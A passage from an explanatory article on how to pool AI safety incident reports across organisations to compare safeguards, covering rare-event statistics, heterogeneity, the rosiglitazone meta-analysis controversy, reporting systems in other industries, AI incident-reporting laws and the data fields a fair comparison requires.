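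Some methods calculate a ratio of the two safeguards' incident rates for each organisation and then average the logarithms, which is impossible if an organisation had no incidents under one of the safeguards. Analysts often add 0.5 to each count, a fix known as a continuity correction. But the correction can mislead when an organisation had no incidents under either safeguard. If it had 9 million uses of A and 1 million of B, the correction makes A's rate 0.06 per million and B's 0.5, so B looks nine times as dangerous. The Mantel–Haenszel formula needs no correction unless one of its sums is zero.

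### When the effect varies

So far, we have assumed that B has the same effect everywhere. In practice, a safeguard might stop most attacks on a chatbot but few on a coding agent. Heterogeneity is real variation in effect like this, beyond what chance would produce.

Gronsbell and colleagues handle it with a model that lets each organisation have its own true share of incidents under the new practice. If every organisation splits its traffic evenly, that share is one half when B makes no difference and one third when B halves the rate. Suppose the true shares have an average of μ and a variance of v, and that K organisations each have n incidents. The variance of the estimated average is then:

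[μ(1 − μ)/n + (1 − 1/n)v] / K

As the number of incidents at each organisation grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches v. The variance therefore cannot fall below v/K, however long the organisations wait, and only adding more organisations can lower that limit.

In the table, B's average share is one third, and the true shares have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About two-thirds of organisations would then have a rate ratio between 0.3 and 0.76.

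| Organisations | Incidents at each | Total incidents | Typical 95% interval for B's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 70 | 19% to 48% |
| 10 | 70 | 700 | 25% to 41% |
| 10 | 700 | 7,000 | 26% to 41% |
| 100 | 7 | 700 | 29% to 37% |
| 3 | 700 | 2,100 | 8% to 59% |

With ten organisations, increasing the number of incidents from 700 to 7,000 barely helps. Three organisations with 2,100 incidents aren't even enough to show that B is better on average, because three results are too few to estimate well how much the effect varies. This much variation would also reduce the power of a study of ten organisations with seven incidents each to roughly 65%, and getting back to 80% would take about 14 such organisations.

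Thousands of businesses use the leading models, so a developer could compare two safeguards at 100 of its business customers and treat each customer as an organisation. That would show how the effect varies among its customers, but not whether the safeguard works on another developer's model.

Ignoring heterogeneity makes a pooled result look more certain than it is. Gronsbell and colleagues simulated studies of a treatment that had no effect on average. When the effect varied a lot between studies, all five common methods they tested gave too many false positives, and four did worse as the number of studies grew. Their own method kept the false positive rate at or below about 5%. The *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide for medical reviewers, advises looking first for any signal when events are rare and treating heterogeneity as secondary. That may be reasonable for raising an alarm, but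 not for claiming that a practice works across the industry.

### Borrowing strength from the others

This kind of model, called a hierarchical model, can also improve the estimate for a single organisation. Suppose an organisation has seven incidents, five of them under B. Based on those incidents alone, B looks 2.5 times as dangerous as A. Using the average and variation from the table, the model in effect adds 21 imaginary incidents, seven of them under B. B's estimated share becomes 12 out of 28, or 43%, and the rate ratio falls to 0.75, so the organisation's bad result was probably mostly luck.

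If the organisation had 70 incidents, 50 of them under B, the same 21 imaginary incidents would affect the estimate much less. B's estimated share of incidents would be 63%, and the organisation should seriously consider that B may be worse for its users. With this much variation between organisations, B would raise the incident rate at about 6% of them even though it halves the rate at a typical one.

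Borrowing strength from other organisations' data is reasonable only if nobody knew beforehand that the organisation being assessed was different. For example, a company that runs a companion chatbot for teenagers shouldn't use results from nine coding tools to override its own.

### A diabetes drug and 158 heart attacks

Medical researchers ran into most of these problems with rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. In 2007 Nissen and Wolski published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 42 randomised trials. Few patients had heart attacks, and in 19 of the trials nobody died of cardiovascular causes.

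Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, count 86 heart attacks among 15,556 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 among 12,277 in the control groups (0.59%) across all the trials, so the drug looks slightly safer. But when Nissen and Wolski compared patients within each trial, the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on the drug, with a 95% interval from 3% to 98%. There were also 39 deaths from cardiovascular causes on the drug and 22 in the control groups.

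The totals were misleading because the groups in many trials were very unequal in size. Some trials had tested the drug in several groups, which the meta-analysis merged into one. Many of these trials were short, so they added a lot of patients on the drug but few heart attacks. Rücker and Schumacher then checked 157 other meta-analyses and found that adding up the raw counts reversed the direction of the effect in nine, though none of the nine effects was close to statistically significant. Reversals are uncommon, but you can't tell from the totals alone whether one has happened.

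Even methods that kept the trials separate gave different results. The table shows the odds ratios that Gronsbell and colleagues calculated, with 95% intervals. A value above 1 means more harm on rosiglitazone. For events this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of risks.

| Method | Heart attacks | Cardiovascular deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Peto method, used in 2007 | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) |
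| Mantel–Haenszel | 1.42 (1.03 to 1.98) | 1.70 (0.98 to 2.93) |
| Mantel–Haenszel with 0.5 added | 1.23 (0.92 to 1.65) | 1.13 (0.76 to 1.69) |
| DerSimonian–Laird, which allows for heterogeneity, with 0.5 added | 1.23 (0.91 to 1.67) | 1.10 (0.73 to 1.66) |

The continuity correction probably made the drug look safer for the same reason it made B look dangerous in the example above. Adding 0.5 raises the rate more in the smaller group, which here was usually the control group. Under the exact method developed by Gronsbell and colleagues, which gives small and large trials equal weight, the increases in heart attacks (p = 0.047) and deaths (p = 0.010) were both significant.

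The choice of trials mattered as much as the formula. Without the two largest trials, the increase in heart attacks was no longer significant, but the increase in deaths became significant. In *Rosiglitazone*, Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) found that both increases were significant when they kept only comparisons in which the drug was the sole difference between the groups. Neither increase was significant when they used all the trials, including 12 more in which nobody had either event, and measured the difference in risk.

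This fragility is less surprising given how few heart attacks the trials recorded. Detecting a 43% increase with 80% power takes about 250 heart attacks even with equal groups, and the trials had 158. Gronsbell and colleagues also reanalysed 29 studies of face masks and virus transmission. The estimated effect there was much larger, and all six methods indicated that masks helped.

### What later evidence showed

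A trial called RECORD had already begun assigning 4,447 patients to rosiglitazone or other diabetes drugs. *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease* reports that the trial found more heart failure on rosiglitazone but no increase in cardiovascular disease and death overall, and that its results on heart attacks were inconclusive. European regulators withdrew the drug, and the US restricted it. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that experts at Duke University later re-examined the RECORD data at the US regulator's request and confirmed the original findings.

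*Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) analysed the records of individual patients in 33 trials. The odds of heart failure were 54% higher on the drug (interval 14% to 109% higher). The odds of a heart attack were 17% higher (interval 8% lower to 51% higher). The 2007 warning about the heart was therefore broadly right, but the claim about heart attacks remains uncertain.

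The raw totals were again misleading. Overall, 2.31% of patients on rosiglitazone had a heart attack, developed heart failure or died, compared with 2.35% of the others, but comparing patients within each trial gave 33% higher odds of these events on the drug.

The patient records also showed more heart attacks than the manufacturer's summaries did in 26 of the 29 trials that earlier meta-analyses had included. AI companies that want to combine results should therefore share a record of each incident, at least with a trusted analyst, so that someone can check the counts.

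### What other industries can compare

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. Eight of the nine have both official reporting systems and independent databases. But most of these systems exist to find hazards or hold companies responsible, and their records are much less useful for comparing practices.

The best-known example of combining reports from several organisations is in aviation, where pilots and other staff can report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received over 2 million reports since the 1970s, and they have revealed hazards that no other source had. However, reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. If NASA removes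 the airline's name, nobody can use the reports to compare airlines either.

Records of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife come closer to supporting comparisons, because one study estimated that 91% of such collisions reach the US regulator's database. With coverage that high, differences in reporting can't distort a comparison much. If two airlines were equally safe but one reported 97% of its collisions and the other 85%, the first would appear to have 14% more collisions. At least ten other systems also contributed reports, and staff at the air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the total.

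Nuclear power has separate international systems for reporting incidents at power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. A country generally needs its own national system before it can join the system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency. National systems can pass on only the incidents that hold lessons for others. This works well for learning, but a country that shares many incidents may be more willing to report them, rather than less safe.

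Anyone can report a problem with a medical product through the US MedWatch system, but one analysis estimated that 90% of the reports in its database came from device manufacturers, which are legally required to report. Such reports don't show how much a product was used and have no comparison group, which is why the debate over the diabetes drug rosiglitazone relied on clinical trials. CSET found that voluntary reporting in health care left some incidents unreported and produced data that nobody could compare.

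The aviation model may not transfer easily to AI. US railways copied it, with NASA again collecting the reports, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. They also note that some of the aviation programmes depend on labour unions, which AI companies mostly lack.

### What AI laws collect

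According to Wei and Heim, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted rules by November 2025 that require AI companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights obligations | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
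| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours, or 24 in some cases |

Sidhu and colleagues set out the European and Californian rules and explain that New York dropped an earlier threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, gives the 72-hour deadline for both New York and Illinois. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027.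 In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as largely harmonised and expects them to work as a national standard.

These thresholds are high. One kind of critical safety incident in California is harm from a "catastrophic risk". A version of the Illinois bill uses that term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. A comparison of safeguards based on 70 such incidents would come far too late. The laws could still help by revealing rare failures that other companies can then test for.

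Most of the information will also stay out of public view. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. The public can't obtain them through records requests, and even the versions shared with state legislators and the governor may have parts removed (CalMatters, 2025). The office is only required to publish a yearly summary of what it learns, which Counsel Stack's copy of the law describes as "anonymized and aggregated". The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. In Illinois, developers must publish a summary of each independent safety audit, but that is different from publishing incidents.

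A total for all developers can't show which practices work. Even if California listed incidents by safeguard, readers couldn't compare safeguards within each company, so the combined figures could make a worse safeguard look better (Simpson's paradox). The state rules require reports when an incident happens, but not regular figures on how much people use a system, known as exposure. Sidhu and colleagues compared reporting templates from the European Commission, the OECD and CSET, and found questions about dates, product versions, causes and harm, but they list none about exposure. A regulator that wanted incident rates would have to ask for exposure separately.

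Unclear definitions can undermine even mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting. Companies then did not report cases in which the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

### Insurers and voluntary sharing

Insurers have a commercial reason to collect data that the laws don't require, because they need to know how often a system fails and which safeguards its owner uses. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose a shared incident database that would combine public information with insurers' private records. They also suggest measuring exposure by working with model providers to track how much each customer uses AI. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from such a database,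 but the other authors include people at several insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Their main precedent is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims. They credit the resulting best practices with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths. But AI claims on their own would lack exposure figures and omit harms for which nobody seeks compensation.

Insurers are also poorly placed to start. Trout and colleagues say that most AI risk is hidden inside general policies, so claims files may not record that an AI system was involved. Over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. A hundred companies that use the same model may have the same failure on the same day, so they can provide far less evidence than a hundred independent ones. AI capabilities change so fast that old claims quickly become a poor guide to new systems.

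For incidents that don't lead to a claim, Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST, based on the aviation system. McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, suggests in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that governments start with security incidents, because they already have ways to share them and would face less political resistance. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the main kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting.

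### Confidentiality and liability

McGregor had hoped that companies would contribute to a shared record of incidents, but after eight years few have. He mainly blames liability. A detailed, honest account of how a product hurt someone could help that person sue the company. The risk seemed greater after March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

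Legal protection would probably bring in more reports. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't demand the reports. But victims may need the same information to win compensation, and manufacturers have used confidential settlements to keep product defects secret. A compromise would protect only the report, so that victims could still obtain the original logs and emails. McGregor suggests that company lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without creating new liabilities. That could make one company's product safer, but it wouldn't provide data to combine across companies.

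Companies also worry about revealing secrets to competitors. A comparison of practices could replace their names with codes, since the analyst only has to know which incidents and uses belong to the same organisation. But with only a few large developers, anyone who saw the exposure figures could probably guess which company each code stood for.

An organisation could hide its total use by sending only its term for each of the two Mantel–Haenszel sums and a third term for the confidence interval. In the invented example, organisation 1 would send 10.8, 9 and 9.18. A trusted body could add these to the other organisations' terms and publish only the result. Readers would get a fair average effect but couldn't tell whether the effect varied between organisations, so the trusted body would have to check that.

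Competition law also limits what rivals may share. Wei and Heim recommend that policymakers clarify in advance how it applies to safety information. Compliance should be easier if an independent body collects the data and publishes only combined results, because competitors would never see one another's figures.

### The fields a pooled comparison needs

CSET recommends a standard set of fields for incident reports, with additions for particular sectors. Comparing practices requires less detail about each incident than investigating its causes, but it also requires information about the uses in which nothing went wrong.

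| Field | Why the comparison needs it |
|---|---|
| A stable code for the organisation | To compare practices within each organisation before combining |
| The practice and its version, with start and end dates | To assign each incident and each use to A or B |
| The model and its provider | To separate the practice from the model, and to notice when organisations share a weakness |
| Incidents under each practice, including zero, by agreed type and severity | To count the same events everywhere |
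| Exposure under each practice, in an agreed unit | To calculate rates, including for months without incidents |
| How the organisation chose which uses got which practice | To tell a randomised comparison from one that favours the easier cases |
| How and when someone found each incident, and when it happened | To spot differences in monitoring and allow for late discoveries |
| A code linking incidents with a common cause | To avoid counting one shared attack as many independent events |

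Organisations can fill in these fields without sharing conversation text or customer names. They will probably be most reluctant to share exposure, because it reveals how much business they do. Those that withhold it could still take part if they assigned A and B at random in known proportions, since the rate ratio can be estimated from the incident counts and those proportions.

The organisations should agree on definitions before anyone sees the results. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European template has a field for an incident's "end date" without saying whether that means the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. When events are rare, small differences in definitions can change whether a result is significant. One meta-analysis of four longer rosiglitazone trials found a significant increase in heart attacks (p = 0.02). When Friedrich and colleagues used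 slightly different but equally reasonable rules for which heart attacks to count, the p-value rose to 0.07.
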